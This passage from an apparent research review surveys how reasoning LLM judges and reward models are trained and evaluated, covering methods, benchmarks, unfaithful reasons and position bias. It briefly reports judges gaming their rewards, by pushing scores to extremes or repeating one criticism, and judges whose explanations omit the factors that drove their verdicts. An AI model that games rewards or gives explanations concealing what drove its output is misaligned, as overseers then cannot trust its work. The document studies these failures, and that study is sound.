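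| J1 8B, both orders in training | 58.8 | 39.1 | 36.8 | 57.3 | 42.0 |
| J1 8B, consistency reward | 58.3 | 43.9 | 28.7 | 58.5 | 45.4 |
| J1 8B, pointwise | 58.5 | 53.8 | 9.4 | 61.7 | 57.7 |
| J1 70B, both orders in training | 72.6 | 61.2 | 21.9 | 70.8 | 60.0 |
| J1 70B, pointwise | 71.9 | 65.0 | 13.7 | 68.3 | 60.0 |

On the checkable PPE questions, the consistency reward raised the share of pairs the judge got right in both orders by 4.8 points, but its average accuracy fell slightly. The whole gain came from the judge changing its verdict less often when the answers were swapped. It was no better at recognising the better answer in a single presentation.

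At 8 billion parameters, the pointwise judge scores 57.7% on JudgeBench and the best pairwise version scores 45.4%. At 70 billion, both score 60.0%. Whitehouse and colleagues read these figures as favouring the pointwise judge, but the measure is harder on pairwise judges because they must pick the better answer in both orders. A pairwise judge that guesses does this 25% of the time, while a pointwise judge that guesses, and never ties, is right 50% of the time. The untrained Llama 8B scores 46.3% as a pointwise judge, which is higher than any trained 8B pairwise judge.

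By average accuracy, the 8B pointwise judge beats the pairwise judge by about three points on JudgeBench and matches it on PPE, but at 70B the pairwise judge is ahead on both. Pointwise scoring therefore removes the order problem without making the judge much better at telling good answers from bad ones. Its drawback is that both answers can get the same score, which happened with the 70B pointwise judge on 16.6% of JudgeBench pairs. On the PPE human votes, that judge scored the preferred answer higher only 50.6% of the time, against 66.3% for the pairwise judge, and ties probably explain much of that gap.

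Another of J1's ablations suggests how much of the variation between versions is due to chance. This ablation added a negative reward for wrong verdicts. Because GRPO rates each trace relative to its group, rewards of 1 and −1 produce the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0. The change should therefore have had no effect, unless it altered how training treated unreadable verdicts. But JudgeBench accuracy rose from 42.0% to 44.9%, and accuracy on FollowBenchEval, a set of 205 pairs about instructions with several constraints, fell from 48.3% to 42.0%.

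Differences of a few points on these small benchmarks are therefore weak evidence. The consistency reward's gain of 3.4 points on JudgeBench amounts to 12 pairs out of 350. Its gain on PPE is more convincing because PPE has about 12,700 checkable pairs.

### Learning from another model's traces first

J1 starts reinforcement learning from an ordinary instruction-following model. Other groups first fine-tune the judge on example traces from a stronger model, which is called distillation.

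In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the judge on a stronger model's explanations before using reinforcement learning, because reinforcement learning alone did not bring out the model's full reasoning ability in their experiments. They gave a stronger model, such as OpenAI's o3 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, pairs of answers with the better one labelled, and asked it to explain why that answer was better. The judge learned to reproduce about 8,700 of these explanations. Models trained this way tend to copy surface patterns, so they then trained the judge with reinforcement learning, using a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one.

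RM-R1 also adapts its procedure to the type of request, which the judge first classifies as "chat" or "reasoning". For a chat request, the judge writes a rubric, weights each criterion, justifies its choices, and compares the answers against the rubric. For a reasoning request, such as a mathematics problem, it solves the problem itself and checks both answers against its solution. RM-R1 includes this step because GPT-4 accepted fewer wrong answers in Zheng and colleagues' early experiments when it solved the problem first.

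The 32-billion-parameter RM-R1 averaged 81.2% over RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB, a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness. The best conventional reward model in the comparison, which had 70 billion parameters, averaged 78.8%. But the smaller 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 averaged 73.9%, lower than the 77.5% average of a conventional model with 8 billion parameters.

Chen and colleagues also tried skipping their own distillation stage and starting from models that DeepSeek had already trained on R1's reasoning. At 32 billion parameters, this raised RM-Bench accuracy from 79.1% to 83.9% but lowered RMB accuracy from 73.0% to 69.8%. Starting from a model with more reasoning training seems to help most when the comparison requires reasoning, which fits the earlier evidence on thinking modes.

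A weakness of RM-R1's distillation is that a model that knows the label can nearly always justify it, whether or not a judge without the label could have reached the same verdict. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Think-RM*, avoided this by hiding the label. QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, judged each pair in a set of human comparisons ten times. They discarded the pairs it never judged correctly and, for each of the rest, kept the longest trace that reached the correct verdict, on the view that long traces contain more second thoughts and self-correction. This left about 6,000 pairs. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on these traces, then trained it further with reinforcement learning.

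In one of its reasoning traces, Think-RM compares two recipes for tahu gejrot, an Indonesian tofu dish. It first favors recipe B because recipe A is cut off. It begins to reconsider after finding that A uses kecap manis, a sweet soy sauce typical of the dish, while B lists only soy sauce. A trace of a few hundred tokens might have ended before the comparison of sauces.

Think-RM scored 75.1% on RM-Bench. A conventional reward model trained on the same pairs scored 68.3%, and a judge with short reasoning traces scored 68.6%, even with a majority vote over 16 traces. The vote took about 6,300 tokens per pair, while Think-RM used about 1,800. Think-RM's accuracy was about 13 points higher than the conventional model's on mathematics, but less than one point higher on code.

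After fine-tuning alone, Think-RM scored 75.2% on RM-Bench, with traces of about 3,200 tokens. Reinforcement learning then shortened the traces by 44% without changing that accuracy, but it raised accuracy from 74.9% to 81.5% on held-out pairs from the training collection. The judge's instructions give it six fixed criteria, including safety, and its style of reasoning comes from QwQ-32B, although Hong and colleagues describe the traces as self-guided, in contrast to structured rationales supplied from outside.

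In *Think-J*, Huang, He and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion about length. They chose only 707 pairs for the first stage, favouring pairs that the judge sometimes got wrong, and collected traces for them from DeepSeek-R1. Each trace had a long reasoning part followed by a short explanation. They deleted the long part because they thought one decisive consideration is usually enough for a correct judgment. After reinforcement learning, an 8-billion-parameter Llama judge scored 84.1% on RewardBench with the shortened traces. With the full traces it scored 78.7%, which is lower than the 80.8% it scored without the first stage.

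The two results may be compatible. Hong and colleagues had more than eight times as many traces, and 707 examples may be too few to teach a small model to reason coherently at length. Their clearest gains also came on RM-Bench mathematics, which requires more reasoning than a typical RewardBench pair. Neither paper tested whether the amount of data explains the difference.

Huang and colleagues also use a second model, which they call a critic, to make training examples for Think-J. The critic receives the pair and the verdict the judge did not choose, and writes a trace that supports that verdict. This trace becomes the example to follow if the judge was wrong, or the example to avoid if the judge was right. Every pair then yields one good and one bad trace, even if the judge itself would almost never produce one of them. The judge learns from these stored examples through DPO combined with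 ordinary fine-tuning.

With this method, the 8-billion-parameter Llama judge scored 83.2% on RewardBench, compared with 81.2% when both kinds of trace came from repeatedly sampling the judge. GRPO, which uses no critic and applies a simpler reward to newly generated verdicts, did at least as well, at 84.1%. The critic was therefore useful mainly for training on stored examples.

Think-J also provides some evidence that poor labels do less harm to judges that write out their reasoning. Huang and colleagues split a set of human comparisons into four groups by estimated label quality and trained separate judges on each. On the two better groups, a conventional reward model matched or beat Think-J. On the two worse groups, the conventional model's accuracy dropped sharply, even below random guessing, while Think-J's stayed fairly stable. A judge that writes out its reasoning can draw on what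 it learned about good answers in earlier training, whereas a conventional model has to learn its whole standard from the labels.

Details of the reward mattered more for Think-J than for J1. Removing the penalty for badly formatted output lowered a 32-billion-parameter judge's accuracy from 90.5% to 79.4%, whereas J1 and RM-R1 gained nothing from a format reward. Huang and colleagues also tried making the reward depend on the gap between the scores the judge gave the two answers. The judge tended to push its scores to extremes, a small case of reward hacking, and the 8-billion-parameter version was 2.8 points less accurate than without the gap term.

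### Rewards that measure degree

A reward of 0 or 1 does not measure how strongly a reasoning trace supports the better answer. Two methods from 2026 replace it with the probability that the model assigns to the known preference.

Feng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling*, return to the formula behind conventional reward models. Their method, BTPO, rates each answer separately. The model writes a trace about an answer, then faces a question such as "Is this response good?", and the probability of "Yes" serves as the score. The score depends on which trace the model happened to write, so the relevant quantity is p, the average probability of "Yes" over all the traces it might write. The probability that the better answer wins is then

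P(better beats worse) = p_better / (p_better + p_worse)

This is the Bradley–Terry model with each answer's quality r equal to log p. Nobody can compute an average over all possible traces, so Feng and colleagues use four sampled traces per answer to estimate how the training objective changes with the model's parameters.

The estimate has two main parts. The first is a weight for each pair, p_worse / (p_better + p_worse), which is the probability the model currently gives to the wrong ranking. The weight is 0.4 if the averages are 0.6 for the better answer and 0.4 for the worse, but 0.1 if they are 0.9 and 0.1, so training concentrates on pairs the model hasn't yet learned. The second part divides the credit among the traces in proportion to their "Yes" probabilities. If the four traces about the better answer give 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the first receives 37.5% of the credit and the last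 12.5%. Training makes the traces with more credit more likely if they are about the better answer and less likely if they are about the worse one.

Removing the pair weight lowered a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 70.5% to 59.1% on helpfulness and harmlessness, and from 81.6% to 62.1% on mathematics. A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a pair once all its sampled verdicts on that pair are correct, so Feng and colleagues are not quite right that earlier reinforcement learning methods give every pair the same weight. But GRPO has no weight that shrinks smoothly as the model improves.

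With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, BTPO reached 72.2% on helpfulness and harmlessness, compared with 67.4% for a conventional reward model and 65.3% for a pairwise judge trained with GRPO. On mathematics, BTPO reached 84.2%, the reward model 80.4% and the GRPO judge 50.2%. The 50.2% figure is somewhat suspect because the GRPO judge had no initial fine-tuning stage, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that results near 50% typically come from formatting errors.

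To check whether the missing stage was the cause, they tested the released 7-billion-parameter RM-R1, which had been through distillation. It scored only 55.0% on the same kind of mathematics pairs. But J1, which started from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model and also skipped fine-tuning, improved from 62.9% to 70.0% on PPE's pairs of answers to MATH problems, so pairwise training with GRPO can evidently work on mathematics. BTPO's lead over conventional reward models is better supported than its lead over reasoning judges.

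Lee, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End*, use separate models for reasoning and scoring. A generator reads the request and all the candidate answers, then writes a rubric, an evaluation of each answer and a score out of ten. A scorer reads the same material along with the generator's text, and outputs the numbers used as the final rewards. The scorer starts as a copy of the generator, with an output layer that produces numbers. The generator's written scores affect the rewards only as part of the text the scorer reads.

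Both models train at the same time. The scorer learns to give the known ranking a high probability, as a conventional reward model does. The generator's reward for a trace is the logarithm of the probability that the scorer gives to the known ranking when given that trace. Suppose the scorer gives the known ranking a probability of 0.6 with one trace and 0.95 with another. J1 would reward both traces with 1, since both lead to the right answer. With this method the rewards are −0.51 and −0.05, so the generator learns to write traces like the second.

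Lee and colleagues considered adding another model that would be given the true ranking while writing traces. They rejected the idea because of its cost and because the model might write spurious justifications for whatever label it received. RM-R1's teacher and Think-J's critic are both given the label.

On RM-Bench, the combined system scored 82.8% with a 4-billion-parameter model. A conventional reward model scored 75.7%, and a judge that only wrote scores reached 81.3%. A system with the same two parts scored 81.7% when its generator was instead rewarded for ranking the answers correctly in its own written scores. The new reward therefore added 1.1 points, a difference measured in a single training run. Most of the advantage over the conventional model came from giving the scorer a trace to read, and some of it may have come from seeing all the answers together, since the conventional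 model scored each one alone.

When the written scores favoured the wrong answer, the scorer often ranked the answers correctly anyway. This improves accuracy, but the conclusion stated in the trace no longer determines the reward. A developer who reads the trace therefore learns less about why an answer scored well than with a judge like J1, whose verdict is part of the text.

### Training without outside labels

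All these methods need a label for which answer is better. *ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives the labels used in the reward from the judge's own verdicts. The judge produces eight verdicts for each pair, each counting as −1 if it favors the first answer or +1 if it favors the second. The method averages these verdicts and adds the average of the pair's labels from earlier rounds. The sign of the sum becomes the new label.

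Suppose five of the eight verdicts favour the first answer, for an average of −0.25, while three of four earlier labels favoured the second, for an average of 0.5. The sum is 0.25, so the second answer becomes the label. The three verdicts that agree with it get a reward of 1, and the five that disagree get −1. If the sum is zero, the pair has no effect in that round. A bonus of 0.1 goes to traces that match the label and are most similar in meaning to the judge's other traces for the pair.

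With Qwen3-8B, this raised average accuracy over five benchmarks from 70.9% to 73.5%, compared with 72.5% for training on human labels with GRPO. The bonus accounts for the advantage over human labels, since the self-made labels alone reached 72.2%. Without the history of earlier labels, the average was 70.4%, no better than the untrained model's.

Liang and colleagues used human labels to help select the training pairs, although they describe the method as free of human annotation. They removed every pair on which all eight of the original model's verdicts matched the human label. A developer without labels would have to train on these easy pairs as well or find another way to remove them.

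A more basic concern is that a judge can be consistent and still wrong. J1's consistency reward requires both verdicts to match an outside label, so a judge that is wrong in both orders gets no reward. In ConsistRM, a judge that always prefers the longer answer produces eight matching verdicts, which the method treats as correct. When the longer answer is worse, training rewards the mistake, and the record of past labels makes it harder to correct. If every earlier label for a pair was wrong, eight new verdicts for the right answer only bring the sum to zero.

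In Liang and colleagues' experiment, the share of the judge's own labels that matched human labels rose from 80% at the start to 91.5% after 320 training steps, so the judge corrected more errors than it reinforced. When the researchers removed the wrongly labelled pairs and trained again, average accuracy hardly changed, going from 73.5% to 73.3%.

This is reassuring about scattered errors in a model that was already fairly accurate, but it is weaker evidence about a bias that affects many pairs in the same direction, or a judge that starts out wrong more often. The check also needed human labels to find the mistakes, so developers who self-train because they have no labels could not run it.

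## How often is the verdict right, and is it right for the stated reason?

Researchers usually measure a judge's accuracy on a few benchmarks, which test for different kinds of mistake. JudgeBench tests whether a judge can tell a correct answer from a plausible but wrong one. According to *FastGuide* (2026), each JudgeBench pair contains two answers from the same model to a question about general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics or coding. Because one model wrote both answers, the judge can't rely much on differences in style.

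RM-Bench tests whether style distracts a judge from subtle errors. It has 1,327 requests, according to *Patterning in Practice* (2026): 529 in mathematics, 228 in code, 129 in chat and 441 about safety. For the chat requests, the benchmark's creators made the worse answer by inserting factual errors into a good one from GPT-4o. The safety requests consist of 284 harmful ones, which a model should refuse, and 157 that only sound harmful, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game.

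RewardBench 2 gives four answers to most requests, only one of which is good, so a random guess is right 25% of the time. It also includes questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, where a judge should not strongly prefer one of them over another. Models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench.

Scores for the newest models on these benchmarks are scarce. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured RewardBench 2 scores of 83.4% for GPT-5, 80.1% for o3 and 71.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Several newer generations of models have since appeared and would probably do better. Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results, lists 87.4% on JudgeBench for Qwen3.5-35B, an open-weight model from 2026. DeepSeek-R1 scored 68.9% in Whitehouse and colleagues' tests a year earlier,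 although the two figures may not use the same measure.

The top score in Wizwand's RM-Bench listing is 96%, apparently from Skywork-Reward-V2, a conventional 8-billion-parameter reward model, so a high score on RM-Bench doesn't require a reasoning trace. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) warns that pairwise judges' scores on this benchmark can't be compared directly with those of models that give each answer a number.

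A judge that does well on average on the standard benchmarks may not do well on a new kind of request. *E-GenRM* (2026) tested the 32-billion-parameter RM-R1, which had done well in its own paper, on 373 decisions by shopping assistants, with expert labels for the better response. RM-R1 chose the better response in both presentation orders on only 28.7% of them, barely above chance. Three other versions of RM-R1 scored between 37% and 48%. Unreadable verdicts counted as errors, so formatting may explain some of the low scores. A version of Skywork-Reward-V2 scored 74.8%, but it has an advantage on this measure because it scores each response separately, so the order can't change its verdict.

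### Finding one planted flaw

Most of these benchmarks use errors that a judge can expose by solving the problem or checking a fact. *Tampered ML*, which Ebadian and colleagues released in October 2026, requires judgment about research methods. Its 1,858 pairs come from 981 papers from three major machine-learning conferences. For each pair, Claude Opus 4.6 extracted the details of a real experiment, which became a proposal of about 1,050 words. The model then planned a flaw and edited a copy of the proposal to include it, typically changing 2% of the text.

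The judge reads a research question and two experimental designs, then says which design is more methodologically sound. In about a fifth of the pairs, an edit to one design changes a second factor along with the one under study, so the experiment can't show which caused the result. Other edits give one method more tuning than the method it is compared with, or let a method use information from the test data.

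The labels assume that the original design is better, and language models did most of the quality control. To check the labels, 92 people with graduate training in machine learning reviewed 210 pairs, with one reviewer per pair. They first chose the better design without knowing which was the original, and picked the original 59% of the time. They then read a description of the flaw and judged it real and consequential in 166 pairs. The sample had a disproportionate share of hard pairs. After correcting for this, Ebadian and colleagues estimate that 86% of the benchmark is valid (95% confidence interval, 81% to 91%). When reviewers rejected a pair, it was often because they considered the edited design a defensible alternative.

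The researchers also removed pairs that a subset of models had already judged correctly in both orders, so the remaining pairs are harder than an unfiltered sample. The scores therefore don't estimate how often a judge would miss flaws like these in general, but they are useful for comparing judges.

Two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, did best. They were right in both orders on about 78–79% of pairs, and their accuracy was 86–88% when each order was scored separately. This implies that even they changed their choice on roughly 15–20% of pairs when the order was swapped. The older Opus 4.6 was right in both orders on only 43% of pairs. Fable 5 declined to answer on 7.8% of pairs, and its headline score uses Opus 5's answers for those. If refusals count as errors, Fable 5 scores 73.5%, below Opus 5's 77.9%.

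Some of the remaining errors are probably mistakes in the benchmark. Reviewers accepted 93% of the pairs that at least two of three strong models (GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) had judged correctly in both orders, but only 66% of the pairs that all three had missed.

When a model was right in only one order, it was usually the order that put the original design first. Ebadian and colleagues are not sure why, but they suggest that reading the flawed design first distorts how the model then judges the original. Even when the verdict was right in both orders, several models wrote longer traces and reported less confidence if the original came second.

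On a sample of 1,000 pairs, the researchers varied the effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers. Every model they tested was more accurate when it used more tokens, but with diminishing returns. The choice of model mattered more than the effort setting, since Opus 5 at its lowest setting matched or beat most other models at their highest.

In practice, a researcher often wants to evaluate one proposal without a nearly identical copy to compare it with. Ebadian and colleagues tested how well models do this by having them score each design separately from 0 to 100, three times per design, and checking whether the original got the higher average. Every model's accuracy was 4 to 19 percentage points below its per-order accuracy in pairwise comparison. Opus 5 still did best, with 68.8%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with 67.6%. The drop was smallest for Opus 4.6,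 which had the most to gain from removing the effect of order.

J1's pointwise judges lost much less average accuracy, or none. The loss was probably larger in *Tampered ML* because its two designs typically differ by about 20 words in a thousand, so seeing them together draws attention to the edit. A judge that sees only the flawed design has to find the problem among many harmless details. Pairwise and pointwise judging also often succeeded on different pairs, and the correlations between their results were only 0.17 to 0.26.

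Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged more accurately when told that one design in each pair contained a deliberate flaw. The researchers tested this on 896 pairs that at least one of the three strong models had missed. Naming the type of flaw gave the largest additional gain. Separate reviews of each design, with the criticisms sorted by severity, also helped, even though they didn't reveal that anyone had tampered with a design.

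Some of the improvement may be due to chance, because the researchers chose pairs that models had already failed on, and a second attempt would sometimes succeed anyway. Chance can't explain why naming the type of flaw helped more than saying only that a flaw existed, because both conditions used the same pairs. Outside a benchmark, though, nobody can tell the judge which type of flaw to look for.

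### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

A judge can reach the correct verdict but give an invalid reason for it in the trace, and even a valid reason may not be what caused the verdict. Labels are enough to check the verdict, but checking the reason requires some record of why one answer is better, and testing whether that reason caused the verdict requires an experiment.

For *Tampered ML*, the description of the planted flaw provides that record. Ebadian and colleagues suspected that lucky guesses might explain verdicts that were right in only one order, so they audited the traces behind 8,781 such verdicts. For each one, Opus 4.7 read the trace from the order that gave the right verdict, along with the description of the flaw. A trace counted as an exact match only if it identified which element was changed, how it was changed and why the change was a problem.

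By this standard, 85.5% of the traces were exact matches. In another 14.4%, the model criticised the right element but gave a different reason, and in only eight traces it found no flaw. The share of exact matches ranged from 73.5% for MiniMax M2.5 to 92.6% for Opus 4.7. It was 92.0% for Opus 4.6, even though that model often flipped its verdict. So few of these verdicts were lucky guesses. But in every case the same model chose the flawed design when it saw the pair in the other order, so a judge that can find a flaw may still choose the design that has it.

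The audit depends on a language model's reading of the traces. Ebadian and colleagues had two other models repeat it on 160 traces. Of the 80 that Opus 4.7 had labeled exact matches, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same label to 79 and GPT-5.2 to 73. This agreement makes an error specific to Opus 4.7 unlikely, but the three models could all be too lenient. *C2-Faith* (2026) deleted steps from sound reasoning and found that models assessing the result overestimated how complete it was.

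Judges that chose the flawed design often noticed the relevant issue but discounted it. In one trace, the judge acknowledged "a minor supervision leak" but preferred the flawed design because it disclosed the leak. In another, the judge favoured a flawed design because it followed common practice in its field. Some traces repeated the flawed proposal's own justification, and others relied on a false memory of the original paper. Another pattern was self-contradiction, as with the judge that criticised an omission from a win-rate calculation in one order and praised it in the other. Ebadian and colleagues describe seven such patterns but don't report how common each is.

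Invalid reasons seem to be more common when the better answer is a matter of overall quality. Wang and colleagues studied this with HelpSteer3, a collection of comparisons in which people explained their preferences in writing. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted the main arguments from each human critique and from the judge's critique, then measured how well they matched. Precision is the share of the judge's arguments that match a human one, and recall is the share of the human arguments that the judge found. The F1 score combines them:

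F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A judge's critique counts as sound if its F1 score is above 0.5. By this measure, the critique was flawed for 26.1% of correct verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.6% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.2% from a 7-billion-parameter RM-R1. The paper's summary figure of 20–30% is too low for two of these three models. In mathematics, however, correct answers rarely came with invalid reasoning, because guessing seldom produces the right answer.

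One of the paper's examples compares two explanations of the French Revolution. The judge correctly preferred the first, but it wrote that both were factually correct and that the first had a better structure. According to the human critique, the second contained historical errors, such as blaming the revolution mainly on the king's weakness. A developer who read only the verdict would not know that the judge had missed the errors.

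The F1 measure probably overstates the problem somewhat. Suppose a person gives one main reason, and the judge finds it but adds three points of its own. Recall is 1 and precision is 0.25, so F1 is 0.4 and the critique counts as flawed. A judge could also score lower for giving a valid reason that the person didn't mention. The measure agreed with the researchers' own labels on 45 of 49 critiques. With so few examples its error rate is uncertain, but it would have to be much higher than in this sample to account for most of the critiques it counts as flawed. Gemini 2.5 Pro, asked directly whether each critique was correct, agreed with the labels on only 36.

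### Training on the reasons as well as the verdict

Wang and colleagues' method, RM-NLHF, rewards the judge for its critiques as well as its verdicts. A wrong verdict earns 0, a correct one earns 1, and a correct one with a sound critique earns a bonus. Most preference data has no human critiques, so a second model learns to predict the bonus from the HelpSteer3 examples, which have them, and supplies it for the rest. This second model has to keep learning while the judge trains, because its predictions become less accurate as the judge's critiques change.

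The bonus improved a 7-billion-parameter judge on all seven benchmarks in the comparison, raising the average from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper reports the second average as 64.8%, but the seven scores it lists average 63.4%.) The share of correct verdicts that came with flawed critiques also fell. *RM-OPD* (2026) later compared judges across 16 benchmark subsets. The RM-NLHF judge averaged 71.8%, while RM-R1 averaged 68.3% with the same starting model and 71.2% with a different one.

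The critiques also became more specific. Those from judges trained only on verdicts overused words such as "comprehensive" and "clear", while RM-NLHF's more often included "incorrect" or "unusable". To test whether RM-NLHF's critiques were more useful, Wang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro revise answers using only the critiques. On a set of programming problems, 87.2% of the revised answers were correct with RM-NLHF's critiques, compared with 82.3% with the verdict-only judge's. A policy trained with RM-NLHF as its reward also won 52.3% of comparisons against one trained with the verdict-only judge, and lost 39.4%.

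Rewarding critiques allowed new kinds of reward hacking. When the researchers measured only recall, the judge wrote too many criticisms to increase the chance of a match. When they used F1 instead, the judge eventually learned to repeat the same criticism, so they told the model that scored the critiques to check for repetition.

Two papers from November 2026, by overlapping groups, suggest that training on verdicts alone can make a judge's reasons worse. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, trained a judge called STEP-GRM to list criteria, decide which answer was better on each one, and then give a verdict. Under a verdict-only reward, a judge can pick a winner and then say it won on every criterion. To discourage this, a separate model compares the answers on each criterion without seeing the verdict or the other criteria, and STEP-GRM is rewarded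 for agreeing with that model. STEP-GRM also learns from examples of good criteria.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RightDiff*, trained a judge to first list the differences between two answers and separate those that matter from differences in length or formatting. A correct verdict earns a reward only to the extent that the judge's differences and criteria match a list of reference reasons. Both papers used HelpSteer3 to test whether the judges' reasons matched human ones. The table gives their results in per cent.

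| Judge and measure | Before reinforcement learning | Reward for the verdict only | Reward for reasons too |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEP-GRM: correct verdicts | 72.8 | 74.9 | 76.7 |
| STEP-GRM: correct decisions on single criteria | 58.6 | 54.3 | 65.8 |
| STEP-GRM: match between its criteria and human ones | 30.2 | 27.4 | 35.3 |
| RightDiff: correct verdicts | 74.5 | 75.1 | 77.7 |
| RightDiff: main human reasons that the judge found | 68.3 | 54.1 | 79.6 |
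| RightDiff: correct verdicts without the right evidence | 10.8 | 22.5 | 4.6 |

In both papers, the verdict-only reward made verdicts slightly more accurate but made the reasons given for them less accurate. For RightDiff, the rate of correct verdicts without the right evidence doubled. That judge's accuracy on RM-Bench also fell from 73.5% to 71.8%, which is consistent with the judge having learned to rely on superficial cues that RM-Bench is designed to expose.

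The two papers are weaker evidence than two independent studies would be, because they share several authors and most of their training data, and both tested only Qwen3 models with 4 or 8 billion parameters. Another limitation is that language models prepared the reference reasons from the human comments. The gains in the last column are partly to be expected, because the training rewarded reasons much like those in the test. The decline under the verdict-only reward is more informative, because that reward did not penalise good reasons.

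Better reasons came with more accurate verdicts in these experiments, but they don't always. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 predict the outcomes of 22 European Court of Human Rights cases. Law students rated the reasoning as more thorough when the prompt included a legal expert's step-by-step instructions (4.45 out of 5, up from 3.95), but accuracy fell from 82% to 77%, a difference of one case. Always predicting a violation would also have scored 77%. The study was small and tested prediction, not pairwise judging. Its model graders agreed only weakly with the students, which is another reason to be cautious about audits that rely on models.

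### Does the trace cause the verdict?

A judge could choose an answer because it is longer, then write a sound criticism of the shorter one. Comparing the trace with a list of valid reasons would not reveal this. To find out what caused a verdict, researchers have to vary a possible cause, such as length, and see whether the verdict changes.

Swapping the order of the answers is one way to test whether a judge's stated reasons explain its verdict. In *Tampered ML*, when the judge was right in only one order, it was mostly the order with the original first, which random variation would not explain. So the order helped cause some of those verdicts, and the reasons in the trace are at most part of the explanation.

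In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) showed six judges pairs of answers with one labelled as from 1950 and the other as from 2025, then swapped the labels. On 100 pairs of explanations written for a general audience, the swap changed how often GPT-4o chose the first answer by 30 percentage points. On 100 pairs of creative writing, it changed how often Claude 3 Haiku did so by 71 points. The dates never appeared in either model's explanations of its choices. They appeared in 57% of Qwen3-235B's explanations for the first set but only 5% for the second, although its choices shifted by about 30 points on both.

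These explanations omitted something that had affected the verdict. However, none of the six was used as a reasoning judge, and the prompt asked for the verdict before the explanation, so the explanation couldn't have caused the verdict. *The Silent Judge* (2025), an earlier, similar study, also found that justifications never mentioned the labels. Neither result shows how often a judge that reasons first would leave out such an influence.

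A trace written before the verdict can affect it, and some evidence suggests that it does. A judge almost always picks the winner named in its trace, and weaker judges in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* became less consistent without a written explanation. But neither finding shows that the criticisms in a trace led the judge to choose that answer. The judge may have favoured it from the start and selected criticisms to fit.

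More precise tests exist for other tasks. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) splits a trace into pieces and asks the model for its decision after each one. It also removes individual pieces and measures how the model's predictions for the later text change. Earlier research found that reasoning models often decide early in the trace, and the remaining text then has little effect. The same method could show whether a judge forms its preference before or after it finds the decisive error, and whether the preference survives when that finding is deleted.

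Even a sound trace does not guarantee that the model's final answer follows from it. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) pressured models to abandon correct answers to multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, when Qwen3-32B gave in, its trace still reached the correct answer in 50.7% of cases with thinking on and 12.8% with thinking off. Pairwise judges aren't usually under this kind of pressure, so their rate may be very different.

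*Opening LLM Judges* (2026) looked for the causes of verdicts inside 64 open-weight judges. On pairs designed to mislead them, a probe of a judge's activations agreed with human preferences more often than the judge's own verdict did. Changing some internal components also changed the verdicts, so those components have a causal effect. The paper did not establish whether the judges used the information the probe recovered, and it did not test whether the reasons in a written trace caused the verdict.

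No published study seems to have run the sentence-by-sentence tests on a reasoning model acting as a pairwise judge. Researchers could run them on open-weight models, but closed models are much harder to test because their providers may not reveal the full trace. OpenAI returns only a summary, and Raina and colleagues found that GPT-5.4's summary was empty in 7% to 50% of cases, depending on the prompt. The *Tampered ML* audit also had only summaries for OpenAI's models, so its results for them may not reflect all of the underlying reasoning.

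## Which biases remain when the judge reasons?

Researchers usually test for biases by changing something irrelevant and counting how often the verdict changes, because a judge's reasoning trace can leave out what influenced the verdict. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, collected tests for twelve biases in a framework called CALM, which later studies have reused.

Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, tested whether reasoning models have four of these biases. They compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model from the same family, and Llama 3.3 70B with a version that DeepSeek had trained on R1's reasoning. They also tested GPT-4o. Half of the test items were preference pairs, 100 from each of four datasets: Emerton (general tasks), Orca (academic questions), Py (programming) and Truthy (truthfulness).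 The other half were 400 factual questions in mathematics, chemistry, history and psychology, for which the models chose one of ten answers instead of comparing a pair.

The researchers averaged three runs, but the results are still noisy. With no bias added, R1 scored 76% on the chemistry questions in one experiment and 95% in another.

### Position

On the preference pairs, R1 was right 70% of the time when the better answer came first and 81% when it came second. Wang and colleagues suggest that reasoning models treat the later answer as better thought out because they learn from texts in which the conclusion follows the deliberation. To test this, the researchers inserted "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the answers, and R1 favoured the second answer more strongly.

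But reasoning probably doesn't cause this position bias. DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason at length, was right 55% of the time when the better answer came first and 89% when it came second, a gap three times as large as R1's.

Position bias is much weaker in some newer models. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, ran nine of CALM's tests on five models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. They also sent each original prompt twice to measure how often verdicts changed by chance, and subtracted that share. Swapping the order of the answers changed at most 6 in 100 verdicts beyond chance, compared with 37 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o. The judges wrote short explanations, and only two also used hidden reasoning, at low effort, so this is not a clean test of long reasoning.

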